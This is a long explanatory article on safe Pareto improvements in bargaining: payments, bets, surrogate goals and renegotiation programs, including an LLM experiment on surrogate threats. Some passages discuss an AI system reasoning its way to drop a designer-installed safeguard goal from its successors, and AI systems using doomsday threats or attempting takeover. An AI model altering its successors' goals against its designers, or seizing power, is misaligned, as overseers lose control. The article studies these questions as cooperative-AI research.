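
The obstacle is proving what the default was. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest this may be possible if everyone knows that a player will copy a public figure or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. Without such evidence, a player who knows the contract will make a clash less harmful could claim they would have made a tougher demand.

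### Burning and paying

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add other powers to token games. One is burning utility, where a player deliberately destroys some of its own payoff. This can help make players better off by preserving the structure of a game when an improvement would otherwise distort it.

In one example, an outcome gives Alice 4 and Bob 0. The SPI has to raise Alice's payoff to 5 and leave Bob's at 0, but no outcome or lottery gives those payoffs. The players can instead choose an outcome worth 5 to each, after which Bob burns his 5 units. In a two-player game with no ordinary token game SPI, burning can only produce an SPI that benefits one player. Here Bob never gains, so he has no direct reason to agree to the SPI.

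Payments are much more useful. In Asymmetric Chicken, Alice gains slightly more from winning than Bob does:

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If only Alice dares, the payoffs add up to 7, the highest possible total. No payment can then improve that outcome for one player without harming the other, so its payoffs must stay at 6 and 1. For Bob, 1 lies between his worst payoff and his best, so none of his payoffs can change. For Alice, 6 is the best payoff, so her others can move towards it. If only Bob dares, he keeps 5, which leaves at most 2 of the total for Alice. Going from 1 to 2 takes her a fifth of the way to 6, so all her other payoffs must also move a fifth of the way. This is one way to produce the new payoffs:

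| Labels | What the players do | Payment | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | Both dare with probability 88%, otherwise only Alice dares | Bob pays 1.2 | −6, −9 |
| Only Alice "dare" | Only Alice dares | None | 6, 1 |
| Only Bob "dare" | Only Alice dares | Alice pays 4 | 2, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | Only Alice dares with probability 60%, otherwise both swerve | Alice pays 1.2 | 3.6, 3 |

Alice gains unless she would have won anyway, but Bob never gains. She also can't safely offer him a fixed fee for signing, because she would then end up with less than 6 if only she wrote "dare". If both write "dare", they still crash 88% of the time, because a clash in the token game has to stay almost as bad as before.

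Both players can gain if there is a better outcome they would never reach by default. Suppose each player gets 5 for winning, and Bob can also concede completely, which gives Alice 8 and Bob 0. Bob would never do this by default, since swerving is always better for him. But with payments, the players can share the total of 8, and every payoff can move halfway towards 5. A clash then gives each player −2 instead of −9.

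More generally, payments allow an SPI if no surviving outcome has the highest total payoff in the full game, because every player can then receive a small bonus. If some surviving outcomes have the highest total, their payoffs can't change. An SPI then exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is the player's best or worst, and the player has another payoff that can rise.

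These payments are part of a joint contract. Letting each player promise payments separately can make things worse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with another version of Chicken. In the outcome with the highest total payoff, Alice swerves and gets 1, while Bob goes straight and gets 2. Before they play, Alice promises to pay Bob 20 if this outcome occurs. Swerving is now always worse for her than going straight, so she will go straight and Bob swerves. Alice gets 2 without having to pay Bob, who gets nothing.

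Geffner and colleagues show that players can avoid most such problems by promising small, limited payments over many rounds, with each player free to end the process. But the players need to know which equilibrium they would otherwise fall back on, because the method improves on that specific equilibrium.

### Selling a bet on the outcome

Payments can't help in Symmetric Chicken, where winning is worth 5 to either player. In every outcome except a crash, the payoffs total 6 and each player gets 1, 3 or 5. None of these payoffs can change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this limit by adding an outside bettor.

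The players agree that both will swerve, whatever labels they write. If only one writes "dare", that player receives 2 from the other and ends up with 5, while the other ends up with 1. If both write "dare", each pays 12 to whoever holds a security that the players sold in advance, which leaves each with −9, as if they had crashed. The security pays 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise.

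In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6, so both dare with probability 1/36. The security is therefore worth 24/36, or 2/3. If a bettor pays the full 2/3, the players' expected total payoff rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest possible. Each player receives half the price whatever the outcome, so all their payoffs rise by 1/3 and the game keeps its structure.

The players don't need to agree on any probabilities, but the bettor has to estimate them and can lose money. Competition between well-informed bettors would push the price of the security towards its expected value. If the price equals the expected value under some set of beliefs, the players' expected total under those beliefs is the highest the game allows. Any positive price is enough for an SPI. If a bettor thinks every surviving outcome is possible, the method fails only when all those outcomes already have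 the highest total in the full game, because the security would then never pay anything.

The sale must not affect how the players choose their labels. The players could raise the price by committing to dare before the sale, so they must make no such commitments. The bettor profits from clashes, so the bettor must have no way to influence the players. The price could also reveal what the bettor expects, so an independent party should hold the money until the game is over. If nobody will bet, two groups playing separate games could swap securities.

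The same method works in the Costly War game. In the earlier version with a 10% chance of war, the security would pay 200 after a war, so it would be worth 20. Each side's expected payoff would rise from 40 to 50. But each side would still have a reason to arm, because if Alice alone armed, she would expect 60 and Bob 40.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer utility without loss and have no budget limits. This is a strong assumption for serious conflicts, because the largest payments are due when the players would otherwise have fought. A country that has just avoided a war would have to pay as much as the war would have cost it, and would be strongly tempted to refuse.

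### How often the methods work

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared these methods on the random games mentioned earlier, 50,000 of each size, with every payoff drawn between 0 and 1. For each method they recorded whether an SPI existed and how much the best one raised the players' total payoff, treating all surviving outcomes as equally likely. They left out the outside bettor, for which the theoretical results are already strong.

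| Method | Games with an SPI | With stronger dominance | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs for representatives | 6.4% | 8.5% | 0.042 |
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 10.0% | 0.044 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 13.5% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 16.4% | 0.049 |
| One agreed outcome with payments | 10.1% | 13.8% | 0.050 |
| New payoffs with payments | 12.1% | 18.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 51.6% | 0.151 |

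The stronger dominance assumption also removes options that are always worse than some random mixture of others. Suppose one option always gives Alice 1. Two others give her 3 and 0 if Bob makes one choice, and 0 and 3 if he makes the other. Neither is always better than the first option, but tossing a coin between them gives her 1.5 on average, whatever Bob does. Removing such options made SPIs between 11% and 54% more common, depending on the method. It doesn't help in every game, because the only outcome left can be one that is already the best for everyone.

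Token games with payments allow SPIs in far more games than the other methods do, mostly because they allow SPIs that benefit only one player, like the one in Asymmetric Chicken. These account for 71% of the games in which the method works. Both players can gain in only about 13% of all games, compared with 12% when they give representatives new payoffs and also make payments. The method's lead is therefore much smaller if each player will sign only when it might gain something.

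### How hard it is to agree on one

A game may have several SPIs, and the players may rank them differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treated the choice as a bargaining problem in which the players get no improvement if they fail to agree. They measured how often both players could gain but preferred different SPIs. In those games, they also measured what share of their maximum gain a player gets under the other's favourite SPI and under the Nash bargaining solution.

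| Method | Games with different favourites | Share at the other's favourite | Share at Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs for representatives | 0.2% | 46% | 82% |
| One agreed outcome | 2.7% | 14% | 67% |
| Token game | 3.2% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with burning | 3.2% | 14% | 68% |
| One agreed outcome with payments | 5.4% | 10% | 55% |
| New payoffs with payments | 7.4% | 7% | 54% |
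| Token game with payments | 8.3% | 9% | 62% |

Payments make agreement harder because they let the players move gains from one to the other. Giving representatives new payoffs leaves the players less to argue about, partly because there are fewer SPIs to choose from. These figures probably understate the difficulty, because they assume that both players know how much each SPI is worth to the other. In reality, those values depend on private beliefs about how the game would go, which players may misrepresent to get a better deal.

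### What random games leave out

The experiment compares the methods on the same games, so it shows that the advantage of payments doesn't depend on a few chosen examples. The pattern was similar when payoffs were drawn from a normal distribution. But the percentages don't measure how often real conflicts have SPIs.

Several of the methods for achieving safe Pareto improvements depend on options that the players would never use by default. How often random games contain such options depends on the size of the game. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) shows that if one player has two actions and the other has n, the chance that repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leaves a single outcome falls in proportion to 1/√n. Sauerberg and Oesterheld likewise found fewer reducible games at larger sizes. In a real dispute, the number of actions depends partly on how finely the dispute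 is described.

The type of game matters too. In *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues tested existing algorithms on many kinds of games and found surprisingly large differences in performance between them. Games with independent random payoffs are only one kind, and they particularly favour payments. Two outcomes in such a game almost never have the same total payoff, so a single outcome nearly always has the highest total. Payments then work if that outcome is the best or worst surviving outcome for either player. By contrast, when parties divide a fixed prize, every full division has the same total. Payments alone can't produce an SPI in the Costly War game or in Symmetric Chicken, and the experiment would almost never have generated a game like either.

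## Redirecting threats to harmless targets with surrogate goals

Most of the improvements described so far depend on a contract between the parties. Someone who expects threats can sometimes do without a contract by giving threateners a different target. If a person or an AI system comes to care about something harmless, a threatener can threaten that instead, and carrying out the threat then destroys nothing the person or system originally valued. Researchers call this new concern a surrogate goal.

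Baumann gives an example in which Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays him. Alice makes herself care strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so Bob can now threaten to create one instead. Alice may still pay to prevent this, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she survives. Surrogate goals therefore only remove the harm from threats that fail, and the target can still lose money to extortion.

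Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld later generalised it into SPIs. The Demand Game contains a two-sided version, because both commissions treat a harmless clash as if it were a war.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently considered a similar idea. He was concerned about an AI system that contains a full description of human values. Extortionists could threaten such a system with whatever humans would hate most, and an error that reversed the sign of its goals would make it pursue that outcome. As a safeguard, designers could make the system regard one harmless event as the worst thing possible, such as a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If its goals were then reversed,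 it would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which would still be a catastrophe but would spare people a fate worse than death.

Yudkowsky concluded that this safeguard would fail. The system would realise that the event was likely only because the system cared about it, so it would leave the goal out of any successor it built. A possible fix is to choose an event that would occasionally happen anyway, and make the system care just enough to spend a little effort preventing it. Baumann suggests making the agent value keeping its current goals, but doesn't know how to do this without also blocking useful changes. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance may not need to change its goals, because it can decide to take threats about spheres seriously.

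### Conditions for a good surrogate goal

A surrogate goal shouldn't distract the agent from its other goals. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur by chance, so Alice can ignore them unless someone makes a threat. Alternatively, she could care about spheres only when someone creates them to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to recognise threats.

The surrogate goal should also be separate from the original one. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, a death threat would target both goals. Even if the goals are separate, Bob might threaten both to maximize the pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests a goal that can be violated to any degree. If Alice hates larger spheres more, Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to create a larger sphere, without adding a death threat.

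Bob also has to believe that Alice's new goal is real. If he thinks it is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before. She still wants to live, so she responds as she would have without the surrogate goal and is no worse off. Once she has changed her goals, however, she has a reason to hide the new one, because people who know about it can use it against her. She will therefore find it easier to announce the change before she makes it. An AI system could avoid this problem if others can inspect its goals or if its developers give it the surrogate goal from the start.

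The most demanding condition is threatener-neutrality, which means the surrogate goal makes threats neither more nor less attractive to a threatener. If it made threats more attractive, Alice would face more extortion. If it made them less attractive, threateners might retaliate against her, as they might if she committed never to give in. They would target her original goal, since that is what she cares about when she decides whether to adopt the surrogate.

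Neutrality is hard to maintain because either threat can become easier or harder to carry out while the other stays the same. Creating a sphere may be easier than murder because it is legal, and advances in mining could make it easier still. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal that is exposed to threats in much the same way as the original, or a rule that selects a different surrogate goal for each set of circumstances.

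### Concession equivalence

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda states the required behaviour more precisely. DiGiovanni defines a surrogate threat as a claim that the threatener will cause some outcome if the target refuses a demand, where causing it would cost the threatener something but would not harm the target's original goal. The target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for every demand and equally credible threats,

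P(concede to a surrogate threat that costs the threatener c) = P(concede to a real threat that costs the threatener αc).

α is the ratio of the threatener's costs of carrying out each threat. An agent can follow such a policy without changing its goals more broadly.

Suppose a threatener demands 20 and always acts if refused. Carrying out the real threat would cost it 10 and the target 100, and the target gives in 70% of the time. The threatener expects 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11, and the target expects to lose 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44. The table compares this with surrogate threats that are equally likely to succeed:

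| Threat | Cost of carrying it out | Threatener expects | Target expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10 | 11 | −44 |
| Surrogate, α = 1 | 10 | 11 | −14 |
| Surrogate, α = 1.25 | 8 | 11.6 | −14 |
| Surrogate, α = 2 | 5 | 12.5 | −14 |

With α = 1, the threatener has no reason to prefer either threat. DiGiovanni therefore makes α slightly greater than 1, so that the threatener prefers the surrogate threat but its incentives when choosing a demand hardly change. Both sides then do better whatever the threatener demands, so the policy is approximately an SPI.

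The improvement is only approximate because a higher α can prompt threats that nobody would otherwise make. If the real threat cost 50 to carry out, the threatener would expect a payoff of 14 − 15 = −1 and wouldn't make the threat. With α = 1.25, an equally effective surrogate threat costs 40 and gives the threatener an expected payoff of 2, so the target expects to lose 14 instead of nothing. With α = 1.01, the surrogate threat costs 49.5 and still isn't worth making.

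A larger α helps when the threatener isn't sure the policy is genuine, because it compensates the threatener for that risk. Suppose the threatener in the table thinks there is a 10% chance that the target is pretending and will refuse any surrogate threat. It will then prefer the surrogate threat only if carrying it out lowers the threatener's payoff by less than about 4.3, so α has to be at least 2.3. If it thinks the chance is above 21%, it will prefer the real threat even if carrying out the surrogate threat wouldn't lower its payoff at all.

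### When the costs are private

The target often doesn't know how much each threat would cost the threatener. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this with a threatener who privately knows how carrying out a threat would affect its reputation and how third parties would react. Let θ_O be its payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ_S its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate goal. It threatens the surrogate goal only if θ_S > θ_O. If T is the harm from a real threat and p is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat, the surrogate goal saves the target on average

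p · T · P(θ_S > θ_O).

The target can increase this saving by making the surrogate goal a more attractive target, but a threatener that loses less by carrying out its threat can also demand more. Baumann estimates the target's resulting loss with Nash's bargaining solution. If the threat is fully credible, the target loses half of whatever the threatener saves by targeting the surrogate goal, so its average loss is half the expected value of θ_S − θ_O, counting negative differences as zero.

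In Baumann's example, both payoffs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The average of θ_O is 0 and that of θ_S is μ, which measures how much the surrogate goal favours the threatener. This gives the following results for a mild threat with p · T = 1 and a severe one with p · T = 10:

| μ | Threats redirected | Bargaining loss | Net gain, mild threat | Net gain, severe threat |
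|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.02 | −0.10 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | −0.52 | 8.3 |

A surrogate goal that is neutral on average redirects only half of the threats. Redirecting nearly all of them is worthwhile when the threats are severe, but when they are mild, the losses outweigh the benefits. If there were no private information, a tiny concession would redirect every threat.

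The threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about each goal. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, treats the target's vulnerability through the original and surrogate goals as random quantities X_i and X_s. This vulnerability can also include the cost of acting and the risk of punishment by third parties. If U(x) is the threatener's payoff from threatening a goal with vulnerability x, it chooses the surrogate goal only if

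E[U(X_s)] > E[U(X_i)].

If U is a straight line, only the average vulnerabilities matter. But a threatener may particularly want to avoid a target that turns out not to care. One of Baumann's examples uses U(x) = 1 − 1/x and lognormal distributions, which suit quantities that are products of many independent factors. If the threatener knows the original vulnerability exactly and the logarithm of the surrogate vulnerability has a standard deviation of 1, the surrogate vulnerability must be about 2.7 times the original on average, so the target would have to give up a lot of bargaining power. A threatener who likes taking risks would have the opposite preference, and Baumann leaves open which case is more realistic.

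### Credibility and third parties

People usually infer what others care about from what they do. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that this conflicts with the condition that a surrogate goal shouldn't distract the agent. Someone who constantly avoids danger clearly wants to live, but an agent that never acts on its surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres gives no evidence that it has that goal. The agent could spend resources on preventing spheres to make the goal believable, but this would be wasteful. Transparent AI systems would not have to prove their goals in this way.

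Threateners may also rely on what they know about people in general. The longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a fight, in which an opponent throws punches because everyone dislikes being punched. The opponent is unlikely to believe a fighter who claims to mind a tap on the chest even more. For this surrogate goal to work, much of the population would have to adopt it, which may partly explain why surrogate goals seem so rare. A punch can also knock a person out, and it is hard to make a tap on the chest affect the rest of the fight in the same way.

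Threats against one person often affect others. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on her whole family, while a threat to create her sphere affects only her, so Bob may prefer the death threat if her relatives choose unrelated surrogate goals. If they all choose the same one, they may lose money to threats that would otherwise have concerned only one of them. Baumann proposes matching original goals with surrogate goals so that the surrogates are as similar or different as the originals. But everyone would have to use the same matching, and some would have reasons not to, since a rare surrogate goal might attract fewer threats and a common one might have powerful people willing to protect it.

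### Reasons to become more stubborn

The main objection to surrogate goals is that they can change how people prepare for threats. The target in the earlier example loses 20 by giving in and 100 if the threatener acts. Giving in to a real threat can be worthwhile, but a surrogate threat does no harm by the target's original values, so those values favour refusing it every time. If the target is an AI system, its owner may be tempted to make it more likely to refuse. A threatener who expects this will return to real threats. If the owner has already changed the system, the threatener may carry them out.

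Promising to treat both kinds of threat alike doesn't remove this temptation. Suppose threateners use surrogate threats 95% of the time against anyone who makes this promise, and always carry out their threats if refused. A target that always gives in loses 20 per threat, while one that always refuses loses 5 on average, because only one threat in 20 is real. The target can therefore keep its promise and still gain by refusing every threat.

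Defenders reply that the target should make a stronger promise, to respond to surrogate threats the way it would respond to real threats if only real threats existed. Otherwise, a threatener has no reason to switch to surrogate threats. Critics answer that such a promise is very hard to verify. An observer might be able to check that an agent treats two threats alike, but can't easily tell how stubborn it would have been without surrogate goals.

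This is less of a problem when the agent that adopts the surrogate goal also makes all the later decisions. An agent that changes its own goals really wants to prevent the surrogate threat from then on, so it has no reason to become more stubborn. In a one-off dispute, two parties could send lawyers and agree to pay them as if harmless clashes were serious. Each lawyer would then ignore a client who asked for a tougher line. A client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer than usual, and defenders and critics disagree about how well clients can judge this in advance.

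The objection is stronger over longer periods. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who plans to have an AI system manage their resources in 20 years. Knowing that the system will use surrogate goals could affect many of their earlier decisions, including how they train their AI systems.

Agents can also become more stubborn without anyone intending it. If owners copy whichever agents do best, and most threats are harmless, agents that refuse will gradually replace those that give in. Defenders argue that reputation could prevent this, because threateners could reserve harmless threats for agents known to use surrogate goals honestly. But threateners would have to recognise increased stubbornness as well as the presence of a surrogate goal.

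An agent might also waste resources protecting its surrogate goal. If it feared water guns as much as real guns, it might campaign to ban water guns. A better design would make it fear water guns only when the person threatening it had agreed to use them in place of real guns. It is harder to deal with agents that refuse a harmless substitute to look tough and get better terms next time. In repeated dealings, this could be sensible even for an agent that would benefit from accepting.

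People may already use surrogate goals when they settle an argument with fists instead of knives, although fear of the police could explain this equally well. Baumann suggests that anger over the burning of flags or holy books might work like a surrogate goal, though presumably nobody planned it. People find it hard to make binding promises about how they will react, which may be one reason they don't use surrogate goals more. Where they can sign contracts, the law may forbid the most useful ones. Competing firms, for example, often can't legally agree to make their conflict less costly, because customers benefit from the conflict.

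### Experiments with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can behave as a surrogate goal requires. The surrogate threat was that the threatener would burn its own money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The real threat is that the company will otherwise spend a certain amount on spreading damaging rumours, while the surrogate threat is that it will burn the same amount.

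The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 such scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of which were more than two years old when the paper appeared. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to weigh costs and benefits, give in to highly effective threats and ignore pointless ones, so the behaviour they tried to preserve was partly a result of their own instructions.

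They compared four methods:

1. A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat the burning of $1,000 like the spending of $1,000 on harming the user.
2. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats with the responses that models had given to the matching real threats. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
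3. A three-step procedure first asked the model whether a text contained a surrogate threat. If it did, a second prompt asked the model to rewrite it as a real threat, and a third asked for a response to the rewritten text.
4. The last method used the same three steps but fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

The three steps took place in separate conversations, so the model that made the decision never saw the surrogate threat or any mention of surrogate goals. If the first two steps worked perfectly, it would respond just as it does to real threats. In a single conversation, the model might give in less often because it would know that burning the money would not hurt the user.

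For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and estimated how often the model gave in. They then squared the difference between its rate for the surrogate threat and its original rate for the real threat. Random variation inflates this squared difference. Two identical models that each give in half the time would show an average squared difference of 0.025 from chance alone. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this error, so some of their results are negative. A true value of 0.001 would mean that the rates typically differ by about 3 percentage points.

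Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the single prompt much worse. GPT-3.5 was an exception, because it refused to rewrite threats in the three-step procedure so often that the researchers had responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked better with the model's own earlier responses than with those of the more powerful GPT-4.

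A surrogate goal should leave other behaviour unchanged. To test this, the researchers used 1,216 scenarios in which someone could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat, such as an accidental fire or an art performance. They measured how much each method changed the chance that the model would choose to save the money:

| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Change when there was no threat |
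|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, immediate answer | Poor | More than 10% |
| Single prompt, written reasoning first | Poor | Slightly more than 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The percentages are rough conversions from squared differences. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects because the model responds as usual to any text in which it finds no surrogate threat. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also preserved responses to real threats, while the single prompt changed them noticeably. Those two methods had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements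 about values and personality.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested only the target's behavior. Their scenarios fixed which threat the threatener made, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which goal to threaten. The two threats always cost the same, which corresponds to α = 1, so a real threatener would have had no reason to switch from one to the other. Owners also could not make their agents more stubborn. The researchers suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

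The model in the scenarios could also only give in or refuse, which made it easy to tell what counted as the same response. In a real dispute, a business facing negative advertisements might run positive ones to limit the damage. If the threatener burns money instead, it isn't clear what the matching response would be. A real threat might also draw in a third party that burning money would not affect.

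## Renegotiating after incompatible demands

Bargainers can keep their goals, rather than adopt surrogate goals, and change only what happens after they make incompatible demands. Each side makes the demand it would have made anyway, but the two sides replace the resulting conflict with an outcome better for both.

### Substitutes for war

The simplest substitute is the lottery mentioned earlier, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Suppose that in the Costly War game Alice has a 70% chance of winning, the winner takes the whole territory, which is worth 100 to either side, and each side loses 100 from the fighting. War is then worth 70 − 100 = −30 to Alice and 30 − 100 = −70 to Bob, while the lottery is worth 70 to Alice and 30 to Bob. Each side avoids the loss from fighting, and Alice keeps the advantage of her stronger army.

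With these numbers, the loser of the lottery gets 0, which is as much as the winner of the war would have had left. But if each side lost only 40 by fighting, the winner would end up with 60, and a country that would have won the war could lose the lottery and get nothing. The lottery would then be an improvement only on average. A simulated war avoids this problem if it picks the same winner as the real war would have. DiGiovanni gives this as a main example of an SPI. The parties bargain as they originally would have, but if bargaining fails, they honour the result of the simulation.

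Both methods need information that the two sides may not share. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* assumes that both sides know the chance of winning and know that the other knows it. Countries close to war often disagree about that chance. A simulation only moves the disagreement to the assumptions about each army. In the example, both sides prefer every possible lottery to war, so they can still gain from a lottery despite the disagreement. But if Alice accepts only the 70–30 lottery and Bob accepts only a 50–50 one, they still fight.

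The substitute can itself be a conflict, but a less destructive one. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. They could keep these demands and agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to take over without using any doomsday device.

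Settling a war with a smaller fight is an old idea. In the *Iliad*, Menelaus and Paris fight a duel to decide the Trojan War. In *On Doubtful Causes*, a chapter of a 1625 treatise, the jurist Hugo Grotius asked whether single combat is allowable as a way to avoid war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a precedent for SPIs, along with counting coup, in which warriors of the North American Plains won honour by touching an enemy, but warns of important disanalogies. Some are easy to see. A country with a large army and a weak champion may do worse in a duel than it would have done in the war. The losing side also has to give up the prize while its army is still intact. In the *Iliad*, the truce breaks down when an archer on the Trojan side shoots Menelaus. Counting coup didn't settle who owned a piece of land.

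Replacing the outcome of incompatible demands can also change the value of the other outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider telling representatives to play as usual but to choose randomly among efficient outcomes whenever both make a demand. They point out that this may not work in Chicken, where the winner earns the admiration of friends by accepting a grave risk. If everyone knows that two drivers who refuse to swerve will toss a coin instead of crashing, winning earns little admiration, and a driver who would have won is worse off.

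### The renegotiation program

DiGiovanni and colleagues turn the idea into an exact procedure for program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's. A renegotiation program has two parts. Its default program is the one the player would otherwise have submitted. Its renegotiation function, rn, takes any outcome a and returns an outcome that is at least as good for everyone:

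u_i(rn(a)) ≥ u_i(a) for every player i and every outcome a,

with at least one player getting strictly more for at least one a. When Alice's renegotiation program reads Bob's program, it does the following:

1. It checks whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program, whatever function it contains. If it isn't, Alice's program runs her default on Bob's program and takes the resulting action.
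2. If it is, her program works out the default outcome, â, which is what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. It applies her function and Bob's function to â.
4. If both functions return the same outcome, it plays Alice's part of that outcome.
5. If they return different outcomes, it plays Alice's part of â.

The first step checks only the form of the code, so the players need a template that their programs can recognise. In the second step, each default program reads only the other default program, so neither can detect that the other side will renegotiate and respond with a tougher demand. The last two steps ensure that Alice's program never moves to a compromise unless Bob's does too.

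In the Scheduling Game, two assistants have to choose the same meeting slot, and each side has its own favourite. Suppose Alice's default is "always slot 1" and Bob's is "always slot 2". Both use a function that sends every outcome with different slots to slot 3 and leaves all other outcomes alone. Each program recognises the other and finds that the defaults would miss each other, which is worth 0 to both players. Both functions return slot 3, so the players meet there and get 1 each. The same program of Alice's gives other results against other programs:

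| Bob's program | What happens | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Default "always slot 2", same function | The functions agree on slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| Default "always slot 1", same function | The defaults already agree on slot 1 | 3, 1 |
| "Always slot 2", no renegotiation | Alice's default chooses slot 1 | 0, 0 |
| Default "always slot 2", function sends clashes to slot 2 | The functions differ, so the defaults stand | 0, 0 |

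DiGiovanni and colleagues' first proposition is that turning both players' programs into renegotiation programs with the same function is an SPI. Let f be this change, which keeps each original program as the default. Both new programs pass the check in the first step. The default outcome is a(p), the outcome of the original programs p. The functions are identical, so they agree, and the players get rn(a(p)). Therefore

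U_i(f(p)) = u_i(rn(a(p))) ≥ u_i(a(p)) = U_i(p)

for each player i, whatever the original programs were. Someone gains strictly when the original programs lead to an outcome that the function improves for that player.

### Why a player would choose it in advance

This proposition compares the case where both players renegotiate with the case where neither does. But Alice chooses only her own program, without knowing Bob's, and his may behave differently if hers renegotiates.

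Suppose that in the Costly War game Alice plans to demand 60, and Bob has submitted a program that demands 60 from anyone who uses a renegotiation program and 40 from everyone else. If Alice submits her plain demand, she gets 60. If she puts the same demand in a renegotiation program, Bob's program also demands 60. Renegotiation can help only when both programs support it, and Bob's doesn't fit the template, so they go to war and Alice gets −50. The worry that offering a milder alternative to conflict weakens a player's bargaining position is about programs like Bob's, which demand more from players who use renegotiation programs.

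DiGiovanni and colleagues rule out such programs with an assumption about beliefs. A player is certain that renegotiation won't be punished if two conditions hold whenever the player's renegotiation program meets a program it considers possible and the two don't end up renegotiating:

- The other program responds to the renegotiation program exactly as it would respond to the default inside it.
- If the other program is itself a renegotiation program, and the player's default is a program the player would have found optimal, that default responds to the other program exactly as it would respond to the other's default.

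The second condition concerns the player's own default. It keeps a plain program from treating Bob differently merely because Bob is willing to renegotiate.

Their second proposition states that if players hold such beliefs, any subjective equilibrium in which someone doesn't renegotiate can be turned into one in which everyone does. Each player keeps its old program as the default, or keeps its whole program if it already renegotiates. To prove this, they take a program that is optimal for Alice given her beliefs and wrap it in a renegotiation program with any function at all. They then compare the old and new versions against every program she thinks Bob might submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues distinguish three cases:

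1. **Bob's program doesn't renegotiate.** Alice's new program runs her old one on it, so her action is the same. By the first condition, Bob's action is the same too, and so is her payoff.
2. **Bob's program renegotiates but names a different improvement.** Both new programs fall back on what the defaults would do against each other. With her old program, Bob's program would have found no renegotiator and run his default on hers. By the second condition, her old program would have treated his program like his default. The actions, and her payoff, are again the same.
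3. **Bob's program renegotiates and names the same improvement.** Her old program would have led to the default outcome, for the reasons given in the second case. The new one leads to an outcome that is at least as good for her.

Alice's new program does at least as well as her old one against anything she considers possible, so its expected payoff is at least as high whatever probabilities she assigns. The same argument works for Bob, and it holds however aggressive each expects the other to be, even if those expectations are wrong.

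The result is that Alice weakly prefers to renegotiate. If she is sure that Bob will never name the same improvement, both versions of her program have the same expected payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore also assume that players who are otherwise indifferent choose to renegotiate, because people plausibly prefer strategies with more opportunities to coordinate. This is reasonable if renegotiating takes no extra effort, but even a little effort spent writing or checking the program could lead these players not to renegotiate.

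### When a counterpart might punish renegotiation

The argument for the assumption is that Bob has no reason to treat a program differently if it does nothing different to him. The program that demands 60 from renegotiators supports this, because against Alice's wrapped demand it leaves Bob with −50 instead of 40. DiGiovanni makes a related point about players who offer a better fallback only to those who don't bargain harder against SPI users. The better fallback is what makes bargaining harder attractive, but anyone who bargains harder loses it.

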